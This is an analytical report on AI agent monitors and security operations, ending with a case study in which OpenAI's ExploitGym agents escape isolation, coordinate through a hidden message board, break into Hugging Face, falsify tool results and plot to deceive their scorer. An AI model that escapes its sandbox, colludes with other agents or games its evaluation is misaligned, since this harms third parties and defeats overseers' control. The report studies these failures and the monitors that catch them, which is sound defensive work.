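If the company sent all 4,083 flags to a person, about 48 would be false alarms for every one that caught a harmful action. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 136 hours, and the reviewer would soon have the same reason to approve actions without checking them as the users who approve 97% of requests. A reviewer no more attentive than the August testers would stop only 11 of the 83 harmful actions. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.008%, or one in 12,000 harmless actions, for half of the flags to be correct at the monitor's current miss rate.

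Blocking without review works much better with these numbers, provided that a wrong refusal does little harm. In Claude Code, a wrong refusal usually means one more attempt, because the agent finds another way to do the job. Preventing 83 harmful actions is worth 4,000 extra attempts, especially if one of those actions would have wiped out a customer database. But if the monitor disconnected a hospital's equipment every time it flagged an action, 4,000 false alarms would be intolerable.

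The blocking monitor does not flag the 17 actions it misses, so the response chain for each one starts from the beginning. A company that uses a blocking monitor therefore still needs a monitor that reviews actions after they take effect.

By the same arithmetic, the number of refusals is weak evidence of how much harm a monitor prevents. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 25 checks each would include a refusal even if no agent ever attempted anything harmful. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's recent sessions included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful.

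### What one command does not reveal

The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, so a monitor that reads only the command cannot tell which it will be. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. Depending on a settings file in the project, the command may delete temporary files or the source code and its history.

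Wu and colleagues' remedy, a system called Caper, runs the command before judging it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. Wu and colleagues tested Caper inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's own check. In tasks where a tool did unexpected damage to the project's files, the share that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. In a broader set of coding tasks, adapted from the benchmark in *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), it fell from 14.8% to 10%. The experiment used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so it does not measure the product Anthropic ships. It also left out OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which has a comparable automatic reviewer. Caper works only for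 effects that stay inside the workspace.

Other harm comes from several steps that are each harmless alone. Suppose the retailer's agent saves a list of customers' addresses in a project folder to prepare a delivery report, then later shares the folder with a supplier, both at the engineer's request. Each step is legitimate, but together they send the addresses outside the company. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that most commercial guardrails judge one action at a time. Auto mode's classifier also receives earlier messages and actions from the session. But Claude Code condenses long sessions to save space, and Anthropic warns that this can remove an earlier instruction such as "don't push". It advises users who need a firm guarantee to set a fixed rule instead.

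Delegation can also hide what the user authorised. When one agent hands part of a job to another, its instructions replace the user's messages, so whatever the second agent does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before the first agent uses the results.

A monitor that has the history still has to decide when to intervene. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,139 simulated runs in which danger built up gradually. In one run, the agent learns that some files carry a "critical asset" label, and later it skips a confirmation step and deletes them in bulk. The monitor should intervene between those two points. The best model, GPT-4o, intervened at the right time and identified the right kind of risk in 41% of runs. It was late in fewer than 1%, but in 31% it intervened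 before there was any sign of danger. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the other models tested were also old.

Newer models do better, though they still make many errors. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI judge each step of a run in light of what came before. The models intervened too late or not at all in 18% to 22% of harmful runs, and interrupted between 11.5% and 25% of harmless ones. These false alarm rates are for whole runs, while auto mode's 0.4% is for single actions. At 0.4% per action, a harmless run with 50 checks would have an 18% chance of at least one interruption.

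### What the checks cost

A monitor needs more computation to read a longer history. *AgentTrust* puts a typical Claude Code session at 100,000 tokens or more. If a session has 200 steps of 500 tokens each, and the monitor rereads everything at each step, it processes about ten million tokens, or 100 times the length of the session. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the reading. Caching avoids much of this computation by letting a model reuse its earlier processing of unchanged text. Auto mode's second stage uses caching because its input is almost the same as the first stage's.

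Even short checks add up when an agent takes many steps. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a small model trained for monitoring, which takes 0.6 seconds per check and accounts for about 7% of total task time. The monitor in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) takes 1.57 seconds per step, which adds about 42% to the agent's own 3.75 seconds. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks the requests that a running command makes to the operating system. It increases costs by 38% and time by 79%, while an earlier system of the same kind increased both by more than 350%.

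A monitor can check each step in a small fraction of the time the agent takes, but the available evidence suggests that accuracy at that speed is poor. Llama Guard, a general safety model from Meta, took 0.15 seconds per step in the *SAFETY SENTRY* tests, or 4% of the agent's time. When Gu and colleagues tested the same model on their harmful runs, it missed 47% of them.

Waiting for a person takes far longer than any of these checks. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Users get more done as a result, but more actions could also go wrong. In the August experiment, people let through 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%. If those rates held in real work, users could run almost eight times as many actions in auto mode as under manual approval before the same number of harmful ones got through.

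## What do security operations show?

The owner of an AI agent can check each action before it runs. An organisation under attack from outside has less control, because the intruder chooses the tools and runs many of them elsewhere. Firewalls and spam filters block some of what intruders try, and the organisation has to find the rest in its telemetry afterwards. Large organisations usually give this job to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches the network around the clock. For about fifteen years, security companies have published figures on how quickly intruders and defenders work, though these companies also sell defences.

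### How a security operations centre works

A security operations centre (SOC) gets much of its data from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on laptops and servers and records which programs start, which files they change and which machines they contact. Other software copies these records to a central store, along with logs from email, login systems and the network, and raises an alert when something matches a rule or differs from normal behaviour. Junior analysts work through the alerts and pass the ones they can't explain to more experienced colleagues, who investigate and then contain the intruder or ask the affected system's owner to do it. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in ITPro that setting up a SOC usually takes a long time, because the organisation has to agree legal terms and policies and export data from live systems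 before the team can act on anything.

Software already acts on its own when the signs of an attack are clear and a mistake is easy to reverse. Email filters quarantine suspicious messages, and EDR software stops programs it recognises as malware. The filters seem to work. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), email phishing was the way in for 14% of the intrusions the company investigated in 2024 and 6% in 2025, a drop it attributes to better automated controls. But criminals have turned to calling help-desk staff and persuading them to reset passwords. Email filters can't screen phone calls, and voice phishing accounted for 11% of intrusions in 2025.

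Beyond these simple cases, according to ITPro, the actions the NCSC considers safest to automate often involve advising a person rather than changing the system.

### Fourteen days and 29 minutes

Mandiant has tracked dwell time, or how long intruders go undetected, since 2011 (TechTarget, 2024). The median was 416 days that year. It fell to 10 days in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Attackers need much less time. A CrowdStrike (2026) press release puts the average breakout time, or how long intruders take to move from the first system to another, at 29 minutes in 2025. It calls this 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. Mandiant also measures how long one criminal group takes to hand its access to a second, which then steals data or demands a ransom.

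| Measure | Earlier figure | 2025 figure | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time, all intrusions (median) | 416 days (2011), 11 days (2024) | 14 days | Mandiant |
| Dwell time, espionage (median) | | 122 days | Mandiant |
| Dwell time, North Korean IT workers (median) | | 122 days | Mandiant |
| First access to hand-off (median) | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | Mandiant |
| Breakout time, criminal intrusions (average) | About 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
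| Breakout time, fastest case | | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |

These figures should not be read too literally, either as good news (detection has become 30 times faster since 2011) or as bad news (14 days is still about 700 times as long as 29 minutes).

The figure of 700 compares a median with an average. One intruder who stays for three years hardly changes the median dwell time but raises the average a lot. The two companies also study different intrusions. Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations, so they cover organisations that discovered an intrusion and called in outside help. An organisation whose software stopped an intruder within a minute probably had no reason to call. CrowdStrike's average covers only criminals who reached a second machine.

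That last restriction means that the average breakout time can fall without any attacker getting faster. Suppose four criminals break into four companies and reach a second machine after 10, 20, 57 and 105 minutes. The average is 48 minutes. The next year the same four try again at the same speeds, but a new automated system cuts off anyone still on the first machine after 90 minutes. The fourth criminal never reaches a second machine and so isn't counted, and the average falls to 29 minutes. The improvement in defense looks like an increase in attackers' speed. This problem doesn't affect CrowdStrike's fastest case, and attackers probably did speed up, but nobody can tell from the average by how much.

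CrowdStrike attributes the change to AI, but Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, since most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Both claims could be true, because CrowdStrike's is about how fast intruders move and Mandiant's is about how they got in. The 2025 figures mostly record people using software to attack other people, so they are only indirect evidence of how a race between AI systems would go.

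The hand-off time fell because attackers changed their business arrangements. In 2022 the group that broke in often sold its access on an underground market, and finding a buyer took hours. Now, according to Mandiant, the group that breaks in often works from the start with the group that will use the access, and installs that group's preferred malware during the break-in. This removed almost all of the delay, much as a pre-approved containment plan would for defenders.

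The defender can also have more than 22 seconds to respond, because the second group may wait before it uses its access, and at first both groups depend on the same machine. An analyst who disconnects that machine after five minutes shuts out both, provided neither has moved to another machine. Mandiant therefore advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent, because a minor infection may be the first stage of a ransomware attack. This is difficult because a SOC receives a great many of these alerts.

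### When the attacker ends the dwell time

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The criminals have to tell the victim about the attack to collect the ransom, which ends the dwell time whether or not anyone was monitoring. In 44% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attackers. Google Cloud, Mandiant's parent company, reports that the median dwell time in 2024 was five days when the attackers raised the alarm, ten when the organisation found the intrusion itself, and 26 when an outsider such as the police or a security company alerted the organisation.

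More ransomware therefore lowers the median time to discovery even if detection stays the same. Suppose five intrusions are discovered after 3, 5, 20, 30 and 60 days, so the median is 20 days. The next year, a ransomware attack that the attackers reveal after four days replaces the 30-day case. The times are now 3, 4, 5, 20 and 60 days, and the median is five days.

Mandiant gave this as the likely reason for the fall in median dwell time from 16 days in 2022 to 10 in 2023. Its press release, carried by Medianet (2024), notes that ransomware grew from 18% of cases to 23%. SecurityWeek also describes the dwell-time figures as skewed by ransomware. But an increase of five percentage points seems too small to explain the whole fall. Suppose, most favourably to this explanation, that every ransomware case came to light before the median and that detection of other intrusions didn't change. The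 two medians then imply that 35% of the other intrusions came to light within 10 days and 39% within 16. Only 4% would have come to light in the six days between, which seems low, so some of the improvement was probably real.

A change in the mix of cases also explains much of the rise since then. Espionage groups made up 8% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2024 and 16% in 2025, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. The median rose even though the share of victims who first detected the intrusion themselves also rose, from 43% to 52%. The share who heard from an outsider fell from 43% to 34%, and the share who heard from the attackers stayed at 14%. The self-detected share would also rise if outsiders became worse at spotting other people's intruders, so it isn't a detection rate.

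Even the shortest median detection time may be too slow. Companies hire Mandiant's "red teams" to attack them as a test, and Google Cloud reported alongside the 2023 figures that these teams needed five to seven days on average to reach their goals. A real intruder working at that pace would have finished before the median victim noticed in any year on record.

### Why intruders can stay for a year

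An intrusion can start fast and still last for a year. A spy may reach a second machine within half an hour and then quietly read email. Spies benefit for as long as they go unnoticed, while criminals who want a ransom have to reveal themselves to get paid. North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs under false identities are even harder to catch, because the employer gives them a laptop and a password and there is no break-in to detect.

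Spies also choose systems where EDR software usually can't run. Besides edge devices, these often include hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. Mandiant describes intruders who copy a virtual computer's disk from the hypervisor and extract the password database from the copy. Because they never log in to the virtual computer, the EDR software running on it records nothing unusual.

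Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives intruders a way back in, lasted 393 days on average, and a common policy is to delete logs after 90 days. Under that policy, an organisation that discovers an intrusion of average length has already deleted the first 303 days of logs, including any record of the break-in. Mandiant recommends keeping network devices' administrative logs for at least a year, but keeping them for exactly a year would still lose the first four weeks. The device itself may not hold the missing evidence, since it has little storage and the malware may exist only in its memory, which a restart wipes.

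The following example separates the effect of coverage from that of speed. Suppose half of all intruders enter through monitored machines and go undetected for 10 days, while the other half use unmonitored devices and go undetected for 393. The average dwell time is about 202 days. Detecting the first group instantly would reduce the average only to 197 days. Extending the existing ten-day monitoring to a tenth of the intruders on unmonitored devices would instead reduce it to 182. This assumes that intruders don't move to the remaining unmonitored devices, though some surely would.

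Automation can also help with coverage. Mandiant recommends scanning the network for devices missing from the inventory, checking that important systems send the telemetry they should, and raising an alert when a machine's logs stop unexpectedly. A program can do all of this continuously. If it finds an old router, someone still has to replace it or persuade its owner to, which can take months.

### Does automation shorten the response?

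The best evidence on AI assistants for security analysts is a randomised trial Microsoft ran of its own product, Security Copilot, which summarises incidents, explains suspicious scripts and suggests next steps. Microsoft reported in 2024 that experienced analysts with the assistant were 22% faster and 7% more accurate than those without it. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the analysts with the assistant were simply more skilled. But they worked on prepared exercises, without a live intruder in the network or a manager to consult.

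*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), a study by Microsoft researchers of live operations, found that adopting the company's AI tool was associated with a 30% reduction in the average time to resolve an incident. The researchers warn that they can't establish cause, because organisations that adopt such a tool may be improving in other ways at the same time.

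IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* compares organisations by how much AI and automation they use in security. Heavy users identified and contained breaches 80 days sooner than organisations that used none. The average across all organisations was 241 days. The 80-day difference likely overstates the effect of automation, because IBM sells security products and services, and organisations that can afford extensive automation can probably also afford more staff and newer equipment. The comparison also combines detection with containment and doesn't separate out firms that let software contain intruders without human approval.

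A gain of 22% looks small next to attackers who, on the vendors' figures, became 65% faster in a year. In a SOC, however, most of an alert's delay may be time in a queue, and queues respond to small changes in a surprising way. Suppose alerts arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and one analyst can handle μ an hour on average, with the time per alert also varying randomly. The standard result for such a queue is:

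average wait before the analyst opens an alert = λ / [μ(μ − λ)]

| Alerts an hour (λ) | Analyst's capacity an hour (μ) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 54 minutes |
| 9 | 12.2 | 14 minutes |
| 9.9 | 10 | 9.9 hours |
| 11 | 10 | Grows without limit |
| 11 | 12.2 | 45 minutes |

If 9 alerts arrive an hour, an analyst who becomes 22% faster can handle 12.2 an hour instead of 10, which cuts the average wait by about three quarters. But if the analyst still handles 10 an hour and arrivals rise by 10%, to 9.9, the average wait goes from under an hour to nearly ten hours. A modest assistant can therefore help a team near its limit a great deal, but a modest increase in attacks can cancel the gain. Real SOCs don't take alerts strictly in order, and good ranking protects the most serious ones, but only if the software identifies them correctly.

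Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*, an independent study from the University of Oxford. The practitioners attributed most of the excess alerts to what the study calls benign triggers, where the detector correctly flags something unusual that has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a rarely used tool. The analyst needs to know what the administrator was supposed to be doing, which the retailer's analyst did not know. The sample is small and the study predates current AI models, which could look up a maintenance schedule or message the administrator in seconds if the organisation gave them access.

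Organisations can also reduce the number of alerts at the source. Mandiant suggests giving staff a central store of approved tools, so that fewer of them install unusual programs and the remaining ones stand out. It also suggests combining related alerts into one case. If an intruder sets off 12 alerts and software links them, the analyst opens one case with 12 pieces of evidence, which is quicker to handle and harder to dismiss.

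### The rise in automated attacks since September 2026

In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates over the summer, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that organisations in several sectors had told the NCSC of incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". Security testers built these packages of AI agents to probe their clients' systems, and criminals now run them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. The NCSC gave no count of incidents, so the size of the rise is unknown.

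The agents mostly use old methods. Infosecurity Magazine lists leaked or default passwords, badly configured cloud systems, and weaknesses in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. According to the NCSC, good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Many organisations had this advice for years and did not follow it. They could often get away with this when searching for a forgotten password took a person's time. That is no longer fairly safe, because an agent can try every possible way in with almost no human effort.

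For now, the frameworks are also easy to detect, because they work fast and exhaustively, making many requests and leaving many traces. But this noise also adds to the alert queue. If a hundred clumsy agents are testing a company's login page, an analyst may take longer to notice an intruder who already has a password. Simple automatic measures such as request limits work well against this kind of attack, since they remove most of the noise before it reaches a person. The NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. It expects AI-based defence to become the best answer eventually, but says such programmes need time to mature.

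### A hardened network with nobody defending it

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two new OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

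*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a simulated company that keeps its office, management and research systems in separate domains, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and has a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started on a machine connected to the company's network, but had no account there. It had to recover the stored form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research systems. The models used experiments to test hypotheses about how the protected services worked, and built or repaired their own tools. The median time and cost per run were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

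The network ran automated endpoint protection, so the result is evidence against relying on such software alone. But there was no SOC, and neither a person nor an AI responded to anything the models did. The test therefore measures how fast a model can act when nobody tries to stop it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the test is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

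Other conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because that feature ran poorly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. On the other hand, it lacked the careless users and forgotten old systems that make real networks easier to attack. Haigh thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

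At 15.4 hours, the faster model could have finished about 20 times within the 14-day median dwell time. But if a SOC had noticed it in the first hour and could disconnect machines immediately, the model would still have had more than 14 hours of work left. A model that learns by trial and error also makes many errors, any of which might set off an alert. AISI could run the same test with a SOC on duty to find out how many alerts the model's experiments cause and whether an analyst notices them among the other alerts.

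## What happened when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents in a hacking test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Unlike AISI's simulated company, which had nobody defending it, OpenAI and Hugging Face both had automated monitoring and security staff, so the incident shows how the whole response chain performs against agents that no person is directing.

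The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see what its models could do. OpenAI's technical report on the incident identifies two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with hard tasks and work with other agents. The agents copied source code, credentials and some private benchmark data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets.

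The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

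Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's files how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. METR concludes that learning about the scorer mattered more to them than stealing answers, which Hugging Face had thought was the purpose of the attack.

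METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the times and reasons for OpenAI's delays come from OpenAI itself.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | The package store fails, and OpenAI finds intruding agents and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
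| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first leaks data to the agents |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the evaluation |
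| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same agents |

### The first alert came two weeks early

On 27 June, a security tool detected something inside OpenAI's research network checking which machines would accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before, and they kept it until 5 July.

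Recording, detection and triage all worked here. People looked at the alert, found its cause and correctly described what the agents were doing. The mistake came at the decision stage. OpenAI does not explain the advice, but people expect to see hacking during a hacking test. The analysts in the University of Oxford study might have called the alert a benign trigger. With a faster detector, the same people would have seen the alert a little sooner and probably given the same advice.

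Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package store made it fail. The next day, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July with the known weaknesses blocked. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight the agents reached the internet by another route, and by that afternoon they had set up a new message board.

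The clean-up fixed the store, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and still tended to cooperate. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of detection and response. Yet responders had identified the message board on 27 June, and another internal team had seen a message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May. So some people at OpenAI had known the most important fact for weeks, but the leaders did not learn it when they needed it.

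Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was a failure of ordinary security operations rather than a demonstration of AI's abilities. The events up to 7 July fit that description well, because a human intruder with administrator access and eight days to use it would also have done a lot of damage. The events at Hugging Face fit it less well, because the number and speed of the agents' actions made the defenders' work harder.

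### A weekend inside Hugging Face

The first known leak from a Hugging Face server came early on Saturday 11 July. The agents ran their first command there that afternoon, and by 22:43 they had administrator control over several groups of internal servers. They downloaded source code at 00:50 on Monday. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours after the first leak.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted at length in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, including their preparations elsewhere. Most of the actions failed. Frequent failures make an attack easier to notice, but they also make the few successful actions harder to find. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's review of the incident, writes for SANS that each early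 probe was too weak a signal to trigger escalation by itself.

Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security telemetry and connect weak signals of this kind. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the model with revealing the intrusion. This supports the argument that AI can speed up detection, since a person comparing thousands of events across several systems might well have missed the pattern.

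But nobody paged the on-call team about the alert. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* says this was because the software correctly combined the signals but did not raise the alert's priority. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* instead says the signals were never combined into a single picture during the attack, which would make the failure one of detection rather than triage. Hugging Face's own disclosure fits Hatagale's account better, because it says that connecting the signals revealed the compromise and lists among the repairs a system that pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

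Neither Hatagale nor noze gives the hour of the alert, so it is uncertain how much difference the missed page made. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that people began to act on Monday. If the alert came soon after the first command on Saturday afternoon, it went unanswered for well over a day. Cutting the agents' access by 20:00 on Saturday would have prevented them from taking administrator control that night, and cutting it at 20:00 on Sunday would still have protected the source code.

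The number of actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday, but the defenders probably didn't cause the drop. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time around the start of Sunday, and it doesn't know why. If those agents had kept running, the delay could have led to considerably more harm to Hugging Face.

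Even so, 58 hours is short compared with the 14-day median for detecting an intrusion. Hugging Face also cut the agents off without knowing whose they were, and before OpenAI knew its models were involved.

### When the investigators' AI models refused

Hugging Face then had to find out what the agents had taken. According to Mytton, it recovered a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack commands in it. noze identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

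Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Using AI also made the analysis more thorough. The agents had encoded much of what they copied, so a plain text search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. The company found the rest after GLM-5.2 worked out the encoding.

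A complete list of stolen credentials is useful because an intruder can return with any that the company forgets to revoke. But the analysis did not shorten the 58 hours. Hugging Face was already acting to stop the agents when it recovered their log, so AI saved time only after people had begun to respond.

The comparison of hours with days is also Hugging Face's own estimate, and nobody repeated the analysis by hand to check it. METR's experience with AI analysis suggests some caution. Its researchers used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, much of it on AI agents that read the transcripts. The agents missed a large amount of data in one analysis and invented differences between two datasets in another. METR could not have done the work in six days without AI, but it had to accept conclusions that it could only partly check.

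METR also had trouble with refusals until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards against hacking. METR calls this access crucial. A company under attack may not be able to arrange such an exception in time, so Lee advises security teams to test a model they can run themselves before they need it. The delay from a refusal doesn't depend on how fast the model runs, and preparation can remove nearly all of it.

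The agents had left pieces of benchmark code around the network, and responders could not tell them from real malware. According to Lee, Hugging Face recovered by rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of trying to decide which pieces were dangerous.

### Four days to identify the attacker

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, wanting to know whether its own data was safe. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

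On Sunday 19 July, agents in another ExploitGym run were attacking OpenAI's own systems. They belonged to a different research model, but they used keys and code that agents in the earlier attack had left behind. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI first moved to stop the evaluation at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, according to OpenAI's timeline:

| Time (UTC) | What the agents gained |
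|---|---|
| 14:43 | 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Full control of a machine outside their isolated environment |
| 16:48 | A new administrator account on the package store |
| 17:00 | Control of connections that other agents were using |

The credentials for the monitoring tool are the most worrying item, because an agent that could use them might have interfered with the telemetry that every later stage depends on. OpenAI does not report that any agent did so.

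OpenAI does not say how much of the five and a half hours went on investigating the alert and how much on deciding what to do. Some of the time went on diagnosis, because at first nobody had connected the alert to ExploitGym. The time of day may also have slowed the response, since 12:03 UTC was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. All the important alerts at OpenAI and most of the attack on Hugging Face came at weekends, when most organisations have fewer people on duty but agents work as fast as usual.

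The full shutdown took much longer than the initial one. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 folders (repositories) that they had used for messages. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, but it then found another copy still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

Also on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

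The delay probably made the incident worse. If OpenAI had learned on 17 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it would presumably have stopped ExploitGym then, two days before agents in the same evaluation took control of parts of OpenAI's own network.

### Would OpenAI's current monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says that two of its monitors, which it was not using on the evaluation, would have caught the agents. It made these claims after studying the attack in detail.

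OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a blocking monitor called auto-review. Much like Claude Code's auto mode, it uses a second model to check actions that need special permission. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives neither the number of runs nor the miss rate, so "most" could mean 60% or 99%. The difference matters because the agents shared what worked. If auto-review misses one dangerous action in ten, its errors are independent, and ten agents attempt the same step, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through and can post the result for the others. But auto-review would also flag nine of the ten attempts on average, so staff would have had plenty of warning. Replaying old records cannot show which effect would have been larger,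 because agents whose actions were refused would have behaved differently from those in the records.

OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, which would be especially informative here because the agents' job was to attack software, so a monitor might flag the assigned work as well as the break-in. OpenAI says that a separate set of production safeguards would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe. It switched them off for that reason, since it can't test hacking ability if a filter blocks the hacking. A useful monitor for this setting has to allow an attack on the practice target but block one on Hugging Face.

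OpenAI's second claim is that the current version of its chain-of-thought monitor, which reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already used such monitors in July, but mainly on its staff's coding agents, not on research workloads like ExploitGym. It has since extended them to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models.

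A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have had strong evidence even where the record of their actions was unreliable. The agents discussed their plans openly and made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. METR quotes one that expressed delight at finding the message board, and others that considered how to fake their own records. In at least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified tool results, though all of these cases seemed to be small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors read a different record.

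However, OpenAI built the current version of the monitor after it knew what the agents had done. It reports that hindsight improved its searches of old transcripts for this kind of behaviour, and the same knowledge could easily have shaped the monitor. A company should learn from an attack, but catching a known attack shows little about whether the monitor would catch the next one, which may involve different behaviour.

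The false alarm rate is again missing. Suppose OpenAI launches 20,000 agents and the monitor pages staff by mistake for one in every 1,000. A team could handle those 20 false pages. At one in 100, there would be 200, and the team would soon look for ways to dismiss them quickly. OpenAI also notes that agents commonly search for shortcuts and that this is sometimes desirable, so it is hard for a monitor to distinguish acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones.

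Hatagale suggests a fairer test, in which a security team replays the log of the Hugging Face attack, records which of the 17,600 actions first sets off an alarm, and checks whether the same alarm also goes off during legitimate work. This would measure both missed attacks and false alarms. To test the monitor on new attacks, the team would also need examples that the monitor's designers had never seen.

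The reasoning monitor is claimed to have been able to page staff more than a day before the breach. The biggest problem with this claim is that OpenAI had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Staff read that alert, understood much of it and let the run continue. A page from the monitor would have helped only if they had responded to it differently.

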